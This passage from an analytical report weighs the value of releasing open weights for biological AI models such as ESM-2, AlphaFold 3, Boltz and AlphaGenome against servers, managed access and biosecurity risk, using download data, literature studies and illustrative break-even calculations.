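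Because Biohub released the weights and the database together, economists will find it as hard to separate their effects as it is for AlphaFold 2. But ESMFold2 may narrow the difference between the two. It can predict a structure from one sequence without first searching genetic databases for related sequences, which makes prediction about ten times faster. In *Behind the Model*, an interview on the software company Benchling's site, Biohub's Sal Candido said that groups with a moderate computing budget can now predict very large numbers of structures. If so, a precomputed database saves those groups less work than it once did, though it still saves a great deal for biologists who have only a browser.

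### Why a download is not a user

Researchers who study the spread of released weights mostly count downloads, because nobody can see what happens to the weights afterward. Two recent studies do this with data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used the site's internal records to count at most one download per user per day. After dropping models with fewer than 200 total downloads, they had 851,000 models of every kind, with 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, relied mainly on less precise totals, in which any request for a model's files counts as a download. They followed about 1,500 language models that generate text, a group that excludes models like ESM. By their count, cumulative downloads grew from 339 million in March 2025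 to 2.04 billion a year later. Elsewhere in the report, they put the total at over 3 billion.

Download counts can overstate or understate the number of users, whereas EMBL-EBI's consultants knew that their logs overstated it. A laboratory whose automated test fetches a model ten times every working day would generate about 2,500 downloads a year by Lambert and Brand's definition and about 250 by Longpre and colleagues', all from one group of people. A university that downloads the model once and installs it on a shared server for 300 biologists would generate a single download.

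Automated downloads are common enough to distort download rankings. Longpre and colleagues found that software keeps fetching old models that hardly anybody uses. One popular program for running language models downloads a small Meta model as part of its own tests. The researchers therefore counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation, reasoning that a better or more efficient model usually exists by then.

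Derivative models are better evidence that someone used the weights, because someone has to make and upload each one. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the parent model in a tag. Lambert and Brand count derivatives with more than five downloads and exclude copies merely repackaged to run on a personal computer. Spam still distorted the count for June 2024. The count also misses every model that a laboratory or company fine-tunes but doesn't release.

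Downloads and derivatives are very unevenly spread across models. A sample of 2,875 models, about 0.3% of those that Longpre and colleagues studied, received half of all downloads. More than half of the 1.88 million models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads each. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 69% of new derivatives among the language models in *The ATOM Report*, and had more than twice as many downloads as the next eight major organisations combined.

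A funder that predicts the return on a release from a well-known success such as Qwen or AlphaFold 2 risks seriously overestimating it, because those models are at the extreme end of the distribution and its own may be among the million that almost nobody downloads. A specialised protein model can still be valuable with few users, since 50 laboratories that badly need it could easily justify a release that costs almost nothing. But the funder should start its estimate from the number of groups likely to need its model.

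People who download models mostly choose small ones. The median size of models downloaded in 2025 was 406 million parameters, close to a mid-sized ESM-2, although a few very large models raised the mean to about 20 billion. Intermediaries do much of the work of making large models usable. Three groups that convert models into more convenient or compact formats accounted for over a fifth of recent downloads. As with ColabFold, anyone estimating the value of the original release has to decide how much of the benefit from these versions to credit to it.

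### Who uses open weights in science

Published papers give a more direct view of scientific use. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million full-text articles, up to June 2026, for the names of language models. Software then removed papers that only mentioned a model, leaving 157,446 whose authors had used one. Dunivin focuses mainly on papers that used a single family of models, because their authors were probably using it as a tool rather than comparing models.

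In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of these papers used an open-weight model family. Dunivin measured the trend over time using only papers with enough author information, and among those the share rose from 12.8% in 2023 to 35.8% in 2026. The 35.8% figure is lower than 44.0% partly because most of the recent papers that used Qwen lack author information.

Qwen made up half of the open-weight choices in 2026, while the share of papers using Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%. Researchers at Chinese institutions were much more likely to choose Chinese open models. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of their papers used these models in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. They did not favour other open models (15.0% compared with 18.5%), as they should have if they valued openness more. Dunivin concludes that researchers choose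 models for a combination of price, performance, language and familiarity, and that openness may play little part.

The 44.0% also overstates how many researchers needed weights. Dunivin classifies papers by model family, not by how researchers accessed the model, so someone who used Qwen through a website counts as a user of an open-weight model. Protein researchers may care more about openness, since many want to retrain a model on their own measurements, but Dunivin's data cover only language models and can't show whether this is true.

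### How long a model stays useful

The return on a release also depends on how fast users move to better models. Suppose a share *d* of a model's users leave each year and nobody new arrives. Total use over the model's life, measured in years of first-year use, is

1 + (1 − *d*) + (1 − *d*)² + … = 1 / *d*.

A release's total benefit is twice its first-year benefit if half the users leave each year, and ten times if a tenth leave. A valuation made in the first year that assumes the wrong departure rate could therefore be off by a factor of five, even if everything else in it is right.

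For language models, *d* seems to be high. Mistral's models were the basis of 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026, by which time Qwen dominated. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work describing users of open models as "nomadic", moving on whenever a new model beats the old one. Download counts can hide a rapid fall in use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Llama went from 37.4% of open-model traffic in January 2025 to zero by August, although the data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so some people may still have been using it. Llama was still second in March 2026 in cumulative downloads, which can never fall.

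Protein models may stay in use longer than chat models. Rodrigues and colleagues were still working with ESM-2 in February 2026, and the enzyme study that retrained its last two layers dates from September 2026. By then ESM-2 was four years old, and smaller versions of its successor, ESMC, had been available since 2024. The one-year rule that Longpre and colleagues apply suits chat models, but it would exclude all of this later use and so badly undercount the use of a model like ESM-2. However, a few papers can't show what share of users kept using the model, and researchers may have chosen it a year or more before their paper appeared.

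Continued use is also weaker evidence of value once a good substitute is free. In the feature-extraction tests by Vieira and colleagues, every version of ESMC did better than the largest ESM-2, including the smallest ESMC, which had only a fiftieth as many parameters. If ESM-2 disappeared, most of its users could switch to another model, and the main losses would be the work of reprogramming and the ability to reproduce old results. Losing an archive of measured structures would be far worse, because someone would have to repeat the experiments.

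### Upkeep, equipment and private gains

Released weights need less upkeep than an archive, but the software needed to run them changes, and faults remain until somebody, sometimes an outsider, fixes them. Older ESM models could not process proteins longer than about 1,000 amino acids. *Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models* extended the limit to 4,096 by retraining one layer. It also found that compressing the larger models reduced their accuracy only slightly. Such improvements benefit only people who switch to the new version.

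The equipment users need depends heavily on what they want to do. Averaging ESM-2's features for a few thousand sequences takes little computing, but fine-tuning took enough that Vieira and colleagues restricted their experiment. *Democratizing protein language models with parameter-efficient fine-tuning* (Sledzieski, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2024) describes computing and memory as a barrier for academic groups, start-ups and experimental laboratories. It proposes retraining far fewer parameters, which reduces these demands but still requires someone who knows how to fine-tune a model. Lee and colleagues found a similar obstacle in an online forum for people who run language models on their own machines. Members valued privacy, reliability and control, but complained of a steep learning curve and a confusing assortment of tools. Biologists with experiments to finish will probably have less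 patience for these problems than the forum's enthusiasts.

Companies with valuable private data have more reason than most to fine-tune released weights. A drug company that has measured thousands of antibodies can fine-tune ESMC on them, and the licence doesn't require it to share the data or the improved model. It doesn't need to own the hardware either. Tamarind, which sells access to molecular design software, says in its blog post *ESMFold2 and ESM-C* that customers can fine-tune the models on proprietary data using its machines. The post is an advertisement and doesn't include the number of customers who do so.

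Companies also use archives for private gain without publishing what they find. But academic biologists who use the Protein Data Bank usually deposit their own structures there, which improves the archive for later users. A company that fine-tunes in private doesn't improve the original model, even if the work leads to a drug that helps many patients. The gain still belongs in an estimate of social return, although some of it will go to the company's shareholders and some to firms such as Tamarind. It would barely appear in any of the statistics above, because the company may download the weights once, upload no derivative and publish no paper.

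Half of the papers that needed weights in Miller and colleagues' sample had an author at a company, so firms do publish some of what they learn about language models. In biology, Schmirler and colleagues, whose affiliations include the drug company AbbVie, also published a comparison of fine-tuning on eight tasks for three protein language models, including ESM-2. A competitor can use those results, but not any private measurements AbbVie may have used to fine-tune its own models.

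## What open weights add over a server or gated access

A laboratory that doesn't post its model's weights could still let people use the model through a server, or give the weights only to users it approves (managed access). The better these alternatives are, the less open weights add.

Take an illustration with invented figures. A protein model brings its users £100 million a year, after their computing costs, when its developer posts the weights and also runs a free server. With the server alone, they would get £80 million. Openness earns the difference, £20 million, although a valuation like EMBL-EBI's, which compares having a resource with losing it, would credit the open model with the full £100 million. If the server keeps a share *s* of the benefit, then

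added by open weights = £100 million × (1 − *s*).

| Share the server keeps | Benefit with the server alone | Added by open weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | £20m | £80m |
| 80% | £80m | £20m |
| 95% | £95m | £5m |

The gross return is the same in every row, but the return on openness varies sixteenfold.

The share of the benefit that a server can provide depends mostly on what people want to do. Suppose £75 million of the benefit from open weights goes to biologists who need a few ordinary predictions, for which a server is just as good. The other £25 million goes to groups that screen thousands of molecules or retrain the model, and a server gives them only a fifth of that. The server then provides 75 + 5 = £80 million. If the two amounts are swapped, it provides 25 + 15 = £40 million, and open weights add the other £60 million. We can't tell from user counts which case applies, because biologists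 with ordinary needs could make up 99% of the users in both.

### AlphaFold 3: a server, then weights on request

Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 but let outsiders use it only through a free website, the AlphaFold Server. Google DeepMind initially said this balanced researchers' access against commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news story excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief appeared to suggest biosecurity as a reason, but Google DeepMind never explicitly gave it, according to *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, a commentary from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology.

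The protesting scientists objected to more than the limit of ten predictions a day. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. Wankowicz and colleagues expected other groups to need months to turn the published pseudocode, an outline of the program, into working software. They sent their letter to the journal on 14 May, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). More than 1,000 scientists eventually signed it, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*.

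The developers released AlphaFold 3's code and weights for academic use on 11 November 2024, according to an update to Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024). At first the code was also limited to non-commercial use, but it now has the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Google DeepMind still provides the weights only on request and at its "sole discretion", according to *AlphaFold 3*, the page that accompanies the code.

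Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form restricts the weights to universities, research institutes, government bodies and other non-commercial organisations. Users may not share the weights outside their organisation or use the model's predictions to train a similar model. Every copy contains a unique identifier, and Google keeps records so that it can investigate breaches. The terms resemble Celera's, except that companies could buy access to Celera's data.

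The server has improved as well. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a review of the model and its uses, reports a daily limit of 30 jobs. The server still offers only a fixed list of ligands, the small molecules that bind to proteins. EMBL-EBI's training course gives a maximum of 5,000 tokens per job, where a token is one amino acid, one DNA or RNA letter, or one atom of a ligand. At 30 jobs a day, a group would need eleven months to test 10,000 candidate drugs, and it could not test any that are not on the list.

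For academics, getting the weights removes most of these limits, but the terms still cause problems. The Ohio Supercomputer Center used to keep one copy of the weights for all its users. Because of the terms, it no longer does, and each user has to obtain them separately (OSC's *AlphaFold 3* gives the instructions). *BioEmu2* (November 2026) compared several models on tests of structure prediction but left out AlphaFold 3 "for licensing reasons". These problems are small, but a survey of AlphaFold 3's users would probably miss them, since some affect people who gave up on using it.

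### The open rivals

Other researchers built their own versions of AlphaFold 3. One of these, Boltz-1, appeared on 20 November 2024, nine days after AlphaFold 3's weights. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) says the AlphaFold 3 episode spurred Boltz-1's development. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* notes that anyone may use Boltz-1's code and weights, including commercially.

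| Task | AlphaFold Server | AlphaFold 3 weights on request | Boltz-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a newly invented molecule | No | Yes | Yes |
| Run thousands of predictions a day | No | With enough hardware | With enough hardware |
| Keep a fixed copy of the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do commercial research | No | No | Yes |
| Give the weights to another organisation | No | No | Yes |

Boltz-2 followed in June 2025 and also predicts how strongly a potential drug binds to a protein. OpenFold3 came out that October, and the OpenFold Consortium released the model's training data in March 2026. The Hugging Face page *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* now offers seven models with AlphaFold 3's architecture, all converted to run in a version of AlphaFold 3's code. The code has therefore proved useful even to people who never receive Google DeepMind's weights.

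The quality of the substitutes depends on the task. *Benchmarking open-source tools* rates AlphaFold 3 above the Boltz models for structure prediction, while *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* puts Boltz-2 only slightly behind. The gap is wider for antibodies attached to their targets. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* reports a test in which AlphaFold 3 succeeded 47.9% of the time, well ahead of the others. The OpenFold Consortium calls its model competitive on most kinds of molecule, although the software's own page (OpenFold, 2025) lists full parity as future work. Biohub says that ESMFold2 outperforms AlphaFold 3 on protein complexes, according to Scientific American. Developers ran several of these comparisons on their own models, so the substitutes probably look a little better than they are.

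Part of the remaining gap may come from undocumented details. Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, told Science News that some of the tweaks behind AlphaFold 3 appear in neither the code nor the supplementary information. Rivals also benefited from the openness of AlphaFold 2. Boltz-2's developers trained it partly on AlphaFold 2's high-confidence predictions, but AlphaFold 3's terms forbid using its output this way. A full account of the return on AlphaFold 2 would include some of Boltz-2's benefits, though few Boltz-2 users would think to mention AlphaFold 2 in a survey.

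Rivals reduce what any one developer adds by opening its weights. In the illustration, keeping the weights back costs users £20 million a year. If open rivals already give users £15 million of that, the developer's own weights would add only £5 million. That figure is right for a laboratory deciding only about its own weights, but not for a funder writing a rule for every laboratory it supports, because if they all keep their weights back on the same reasoning, there are no open rivals and the loss returns to £20 million. Relying on rivals for the £15 million also costs money, since several teams have to pay to train models that do nearly the same thing.

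Outsiders also can't count on catching up each time. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced IsoDDE, a drug-design system that it says predicts more accurately than AlphaFold 3. The company is keeping it entirely private, and its 27-page technical report contains little about how to achieve similar results, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Outsiders have no interface for testing it, as amorehead points out in *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*. Still, Gabriele Corso, one of Boltz-2's developers, expects open models to match it using data already available.

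For a system like IsoDDE, the alternative to open weights is no access, so open weights would add the whole £100 million. But the company was never likely to choose them. Insisting on open weights could lead a commercial developer that would have offered a server to release nothing, losing the £80 million the server would have provided. A funder that pays for the training can avoid this problem by setting the terms in advance.

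### No measured effect on research

Nobody seems to have measured how AlphaFold 3's restrictions affected research, and doing so would be difficult. Outsiders were limited to the server for at most six months, which is less time than most biology papers take to produce. Boltz-1 then came out so soon after AlphaFold 3's weights that an economist could hardly separate their effects.

The nearest measurement concerns a language model. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) reports that researchers in the field became more active on GitHub after Meta released LLaMA in early 2023. The rise was smaller when the measurement stopped 17 days after the release, around the time GPT-4 came out. GitHub activity is only a rough proxy for research, and the paper makes no strong causal claim. The paper also compares having LLaMA's weights with not having them, so it can't show what researchers would have done with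 a good server.

*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), which covers half a million papers, found that scientists customised open models in 40% of adoptions and closed models in 18%. But scientists who intend to modify a model will pick one that allows it, so the difference partly reflects who chose each kind of model. It also does not measure the value of the modifications.

The events around AlphaFold 3 show that many scientists wanted more than a server, and that some spent months building a substitute, but not how much research the restriction prevented. Some copies would probably have appeared even without the restriction, since the OpenFold team reproduced AlphaFold 2 when its weights were already public. The restriction may also have had a benefit, though not one a developer could sensibly plan for. Without the protest, fewer people might have worked on OpenFold3, which comes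 with training code and data, unlike AlphaFold 2's release.

### AlphaGenome: an interface before the weights

AlphaFold 3's server was unusually limited. Google DeepMind gave researchers broader access to AlphaGenome, a model for studying what stretches of DNA do. The company offered the model in June 2025 through a programming interface, which lets a researcher's own software send requests automatically, and released the weights on 28 January 2026. By then, more than 3,000 scientists were using the interface and making about 1 million requests a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026).

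That averages about 330 requests per scientist per day, eleven times the AlphaFold Server's limit. The two numbers don't measure the same kind of work, and a few heavy users may account for most of the traffic. Still, hosted access can support large automated studies if the developer pays for the computing, so the share *s* is partly the developer's decision.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* exclude companies even when their work is non-commercial, so the January release is closer to managed access, although SiliconANGLE calls it open source. A biotechnology firm could not get the weights, nor could it use the interface for its products.

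Releasing an interface first helps a developer estimate what weights would add, because it can see how many people use the model, which requests it has to refuse and which users keep reaching their limits. It would not collect this information if it posted the weights on the first day. The seven months between the release of AlphaGenome's interface and the release of its weights could also serve as a baseline for studying what the weights changed, although nobody appears to have done such a study. The drawback of waiting is that groups that need the weights may lose seven months of a model's short useful life.

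### Repeating and checking results

A researcher who holds the weights can run the same model again in five years, while one who uses a server depends on its owner to keep that model available and unchanged. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, describe this problem for language models. A company may change a hosted model without telling anyone, surround it with other software whose effects outsiders can't separate from the model's own, or withhold the probabilities behind an answer. In one case they cite, scores on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60% within three months in 2023, as OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both versions of GPT-3.5 in that comparison are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the work.

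Michaelov and colleagues think a closed model is good enough for producing candidate solutions that researchers can verify in some other way. Much of biology fits this description. If a biologist uses a server to choose ten altered enzymes and then tests them in the laboratory, other people can repeat the tests even if the server no longer exists. Open weights matter more to a group that publishes the predictions themselves as its result, or that wants to compare models.

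A better server could also reduce the problem. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that providers let users choose an exact version and guarantee long-term access to it, but they know of no company that does so. A funder could make both a condition of its grant. Its ordinary open-science rules probably won't help. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) points out that researchers can share their data, release their code and publish open access while relying on a model that nobody else can rerun.

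Having the weights is not always enough to reproduce a result. Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, ran AlphaFold 3 on 60 proteins with small molecules attached. AlphaFold 3 generates five candidate structures from a random starting number, the seed, and returns the one it ranks highest. Pazienza kept the weights, inputs and seeds the same and changed only the generation of Google chip. In 18% of 300 predictions, AlphaFold 3 ranked a different candidate first, apparently because rounding differences can reorder candidates with nearly equal scores.

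The practical effect was small. The structures barely changed, and the top candidate switched between correct and incorrect in under 4% of predictions, compared with about 10% when Pazienza changed the seed. With higher numerical precision, the results from five kinds of chip agreed almost completely. The test requires control over the hardware and settings, so a user of the AlphaFold Server could not have run it. But it didn't require open weights, since Pazienza used Google DeepMind's official weights, which non-commercial researchers can get on request.

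Managed access is less reliable over the long term. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to store a copy of the model they used and to redistribute it if the licence allows. AlphaFold 3's terms don't allow redistribution. Anyone who wants to repeat Pazienza's test in ten years will have to ask Google for the weights, and Google may no longer supply them.

### Keeping unpublished data private

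Only about 2% of the public structures used to train AlphaFold 3 and OpenFold3 include a druglike molecule, Robin Röhm of the Berlin company Apheris told Science News. Drug companies have thousands more such structures in their private databases and don't want competitors to see them.

Five companies are using OpenFold3 to get around this. Each trains its own copy on 4,000 to 8,000 private structures of proteins with drugs. Apheris then combines the trained copies into one model and sends it back for another round. The combined model reflects about 20,000 structures but does not contain them. The companies could not do this through an ordinary prediction server, and AlphaFold 3's terms exclude them, so *s* is close to zero for this group.

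The value of the arrangement is still unclear. Sherman warned against expecting dramatic changes in drug discovery yet. For other users, the value of privacy depends on how secret their data is. A biologist studying a protein from a public database reveals nothing secret by entering its sequence on a website, but one with an unpublished drug target may hesitate to send it to a server whose owner has a sister company developing drugs, regardless of the server's privacy policy.

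### Where a server does better

According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold Server* page, anyone doing non-commercial research can use the server "regardless of access to resources". Running AlphaFold 3 locally takes a Linux machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, up to a terabyte of disk space and a high-end GPU (an A100 or H100), according to documentation hosted on Mintlify.

Smaller jobs can run on cheaper GPUs. Pazienza also ran the model on an L4, which rents for about $0.90 an hour, compared with $5 or more for an A100 and $11 for an H100. The complexes in that test had at most 1,024 tokens, about a fifth of what the server accepts. For a group with modest needs, the price of computing is therefore a weak argument for using a server.

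Running open weights locally can take technical skill. Elliott, Simpkin and Rigden (2025) observe in *ABCFold* that preparing inputs for locally installed models isn't always straightforward, and that the results can be hard to read. They wrote software that runs AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 from one standard input file. This makes local use easier, but somebody still has to install the software.

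A developer that can afford both should therefore keep its server running after it posts the weights, since the £100 million in the illustration is the return with both available. If it has to choose, the server may be the better option. Suppose the biologists keep only a third of their £75 million when they have to run the model themselves, while the groups that screen molecules or retrain the model keep their full £25 million. The weights alone would then bring 25 + 25 = £50 million, £30 million less than the server alone. The gap would shrink if someone else built a free service on the weights, as ColabFold's developers did with AlphaFold 2, but a funder can't be sure anybody will do that for a less famous model.

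## How possible harm changes the calculation

Neither Battelle nor Frontier Economics subtracted anything for misuse when valuing open biological data. Studies of AlphaFold 2 also leave out misuse, and none of the outcomes that Hill and Stein measured would show harm.

Assessments of misuse have mostly left out the benefits. RAND Europe, a policy research institute, has rated biological AI tools for risk, but *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) lists cost-benefit analysis among the improvements for future assessments. Funders therefore have to combine the evidence on risks and benefits themselves.

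### The break-even probability

Suppose that posting a model's weights makes some harmful event, such as a deliberate outbreak of disease, slightly more likely. Release pays if

incremental return > added yearly probability of the event × loss if it happens.

The break-even probability is therefore the incremental return divided by the loss. In the earlier illustration, open weights added £20 million a year to what a free server provided. If the event would cost £10 billion, which is also an invented figure, the break-even probability is

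£20 million / £10 billion = 0.2% a year.

An analyst who wrongly used the gross return of £100 million would get a break-even probability of 1%. If the true added probability were 0.5%, the analyst would approve a release with an expected loss of £50 million a year and a benefit of £20 million.

| Loss if the event happens | Break-even using £20m (incremental) | Break-even using £100m (gross) |
|---|---|---|
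| £1bn | 2% | 10% |
| £10bn | 0.2% | 1% |
| £100bn | 0.02% | 0.1% |

The funder should likewise count only the extra probability of harm from posting the weights, because people can also misuse a model that runs on a server. If an equally capable open model already exists, that extra probability may be close to zero, but the extra benefit will be smaller too.

The yearly comparison also assumes that benefit and risk last equally long. Suppose half of a model's users move to a better one each year, so that its total benefit is twice the first year's, or £40 million. If copies of the weights keep the added risk constant for ten years, the break-even probability falls to

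£40 million / (10 × £10 billion) = 0.04% a year.

The risk may fade too, as newer models make the old one irrelevant to people with bad intentions. A few years without an event are little evidence that a release was safe, because an added risk of 0.2% a year means one extra event every 500 years on average.

Accounting for misuse seldom changes whether a large archive's benefits exceed its costs. By Frontier Economics' lowest total, EMBL-EBI's databases are worth about £1.6 billion a year more than they cost. To cancel that net benefit, the databases would have to raise the yearly chance of a £10 billion disaster by 16 percentage points. An archive can also withhold a few dangerous records and keep nearly all of its value. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes this for a narrow subset of new data that could give AI models dangerous abilities.

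Leaving out possible harm matters more for model weights, because £20 million is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe. Counting that harm could reverse the decision on whether to release a model that predicts which mutations would help a pandemic virus evade immunity. A model that predicts the shapes of ordinary proteins may add so little to the probability of a catastrophe that £20 million easily outweighs the expected harm.

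### Which models raise concern

RAND Europe built its Global Risk Index with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The researchers found 1,131 AI-enabled biological tools, 890 of them through a literature search and the rest through experts' suggestions and targeted searches. They shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities, then chose 57 to represent different tasks and designs in eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and predicting pathogens' properties. They scored each of the 57 on its capabilities relevant to misuse and on its maturity and availability, then combined the scores.

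RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 required no immediate action. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5% of the red tools (eight of the 13) were fully open source.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, report that 82.5% of the 57 had at least one open component. They also report no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility, so developers don't seem to have been more careful with the riskier tools. (They give the number of tools in the first search as 1,107.)

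The researchers scored 57 leading tools and rated 23% of them red. They did not score the other thousand or so tools, so the 23% is not a share of biological AI in general. Availability counted towards the score, so an open tool was probably more likely to be rated red than an equally capable closed one, which would raise the open share of the red group.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, surveyed the field more broadly in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which Sentinel Bio commissioned. The survey covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. The researchers used language models to screen about 34,000 search results and extract details from the papers. They then checked 72 notable models by hand, along with every entry that listed a safeguard. The manual checks should have caught most safeguards the language models reported in error, but not those they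 missed.

Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguard, such as restricted access or training data with dangerous sequences removed. Excluding the leading general-purpose language models, the figure was 1.4%. Developers had documented a pre-release risk assessment for 2.5% of all models. They had released the weights of about 23% and the code for running about 58%.

Epoch AI did not rate how dangerous each model was, and many may need no safeguard, so the 1.4% may be less alarming than it sounds. Its 23% does not contradict the 82.5% in the RAND index, because that index covers only leading tools and counts a tool as partly open if any component is open.

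A funder can't put either set of results into the break-even formula, because a red rating is not a probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies the step from demonstrated capabilities to risk estimates as the main gap in the evidence. RAND is building an observatory to keep its ratings current, but plans to reserve the detailed assessments for trusted governments, so the funder may not see them. Developers will get a calculator for rating their own tools.

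The formula still makes the question easier because the funder doesn't need an exact probability and can instead ask biosecurity experts whether posting the weights would add more or less than 0.2% a year. For an ordinary structure-prediction model, they may agree that it would add far less. If their answers fall on both sides of 0.2%, the funder can't decide based on the estimated benefits.

### Why the added risk may be small

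Predicting a pathogen's properties on a computer is far from producing a working pathogen. Chan and colleagues found no published case of anyone using AI to design a new human pathogen and confirming in the laboratory that it worked. They also describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' completion of virology-related laboratory tasks, although it helped modestly with intermediate steps. But in a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

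Both experiments tested language models, so they don't measure what a protein model adds. They do suggest that laboratory work is the harder obstacle, and a protein model does little to remove it. Researchers disagree about how long that obstacle will last. Harvard's Belfer Center considers laboratories, trained staff and specialised equipment real but weakening barriers. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that AI agents may reduce the expertise people need to use biological tools. If so, the risk from weights released today could rise even if the weights don't change.

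Much of the relevant information is already public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes this about language models and adds that they let novices find and interpret the information faster than a search engine would. The funder should therefore count only the help that a model's weights add to existing papers, databases and tools.

Open models can also help prevent or contain outbreaks. Chan and colleagues note that researchers used protein language models during the coronavirus pandemic to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that, given the limits of current safeguards, AI for detecting pathogens and developing vaccines and drugs is probably a key protection. In the illustration, if open weights reduced the expected cost of outbreaks by £10 million a year, their return would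 rise to £30 million and the break-even probability to 0.3%. The £10 million excludes the benefits of defensive work that researchers could do equally well on a server.

Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of safeguards, accepts part of this case. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", but was more concerned about open-source biological tools and data than about drug companies' proprietary ones.

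### Correcting a database and recalling a model

The AlphaFold Database shows how far an archive's hosts can undo a mistake. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that a numerical bug in the July 2022 release spoiled about 4% of its predictions, or more than 8 million structures, and that the hosts replaced them that November.

The old files still exist, because the database keeps earlier versions so that researchers can trace what they used. Deleting them would not remove the copies on other people's machines, and a university with a fast connection can download the entire collection in about two and a half days. If an archive removed a dangerous record, new visitors could no longer find it there, but anyone who had already downloaded it would still have it.

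Corrections also depend on someone continuing to make them. In *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*, Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025) found that 631 of the database's 20,504 full-length human structures conflicted with current records in UniProt, the source of the sequences.

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Chan and colleagues point out that the developer of a hosted model can monitor its use and withdraw a user's access, but can do neither once the model is openly released. Withdrawing the original model would also leave its derivatives working. Epoch AI counted 58 models in its database that were fine-tuned from ESM-2, and all of them would keep working if the developers withdrew ESM-2.

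Data and model weights are equally hard to recall once copied. An expert could check a data record for danger before publication because its contents are fixed, but weights let their holder make predictions about proteins that nobody had thought to check.

Because release is permanent, a developer may do better to wait even when the expected return is positive. Suppose the added risk is equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.25% a year, and a year of testing would reveal which. The average is 0.15%, so with a possible loss of £10 billion, releasing now brings an expected net gain of £20 million − £15 million = £5 million a year. A developer that waits can release only if the risk proves to be the lower one, for a net gain of £15 million a year. Since that happens half the time, the average gain is £7.5 million a year, starting in the second year. Over *T* years, waiting is better if

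7.5 × (*T* − 1) > 5 × *T*,

which means that the model must stay useful for more than three years. Many models won't last that long, and existing assessments are nowhere near precise enough to tell 0.05% from 0.25%. Waiting makes most sense for a model that will stay useful for a long time and whose risks experts have a realistic prospect of clarifying.

### Withholding data instead of weights

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of a database or a model's training data. The AlphaFold Database left out viral proteins for more than four years, and accounts of the reason differ. Safety is one explanation, but its builders don't give it in their main descriptions of the database. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* (Varadi, Anyango and colleagues, 2021) lists several exclusions but doesn't mention viruses. The 2023 paper lists viral proteins among the exclusions but gives no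 reason, saying only that the limits are "under discussion".

Safety does not obviously explain the choice of organisms, because the first release included the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and a later one added other organisms from the World Health Organization's priority lists. The developers may still have considered viruses riskier.

Viruses also pose technical problems. Some make several proteins as one long chain and cut it up afterwards. Litvin, Lytras and colleagues (2025) had to divide such chains before predicting the protein structures in *Viro3D*. Such problems would explain a delay or some gaps better than they explain leaving out every virus.

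Kim, Levy Karin and colleagues (2024) wrote in *BFVD* that the exclusion of viral proteins was "severely limiting" research on them, and used ColabFold to build a replacement collection. According to *Studying the Deep Evolution of Viruses*, such efforts together produced about 4.4 million viral structures in a single year. Litvin and colleagues' collection covers more than 85,000 proteins from over 4,400 viruses. One of its developers said in the University of Glasgow's *Scientists launch world’s most comprehensive human virus protein database* that it should speed up the design of antiviral drugs and vaccines.

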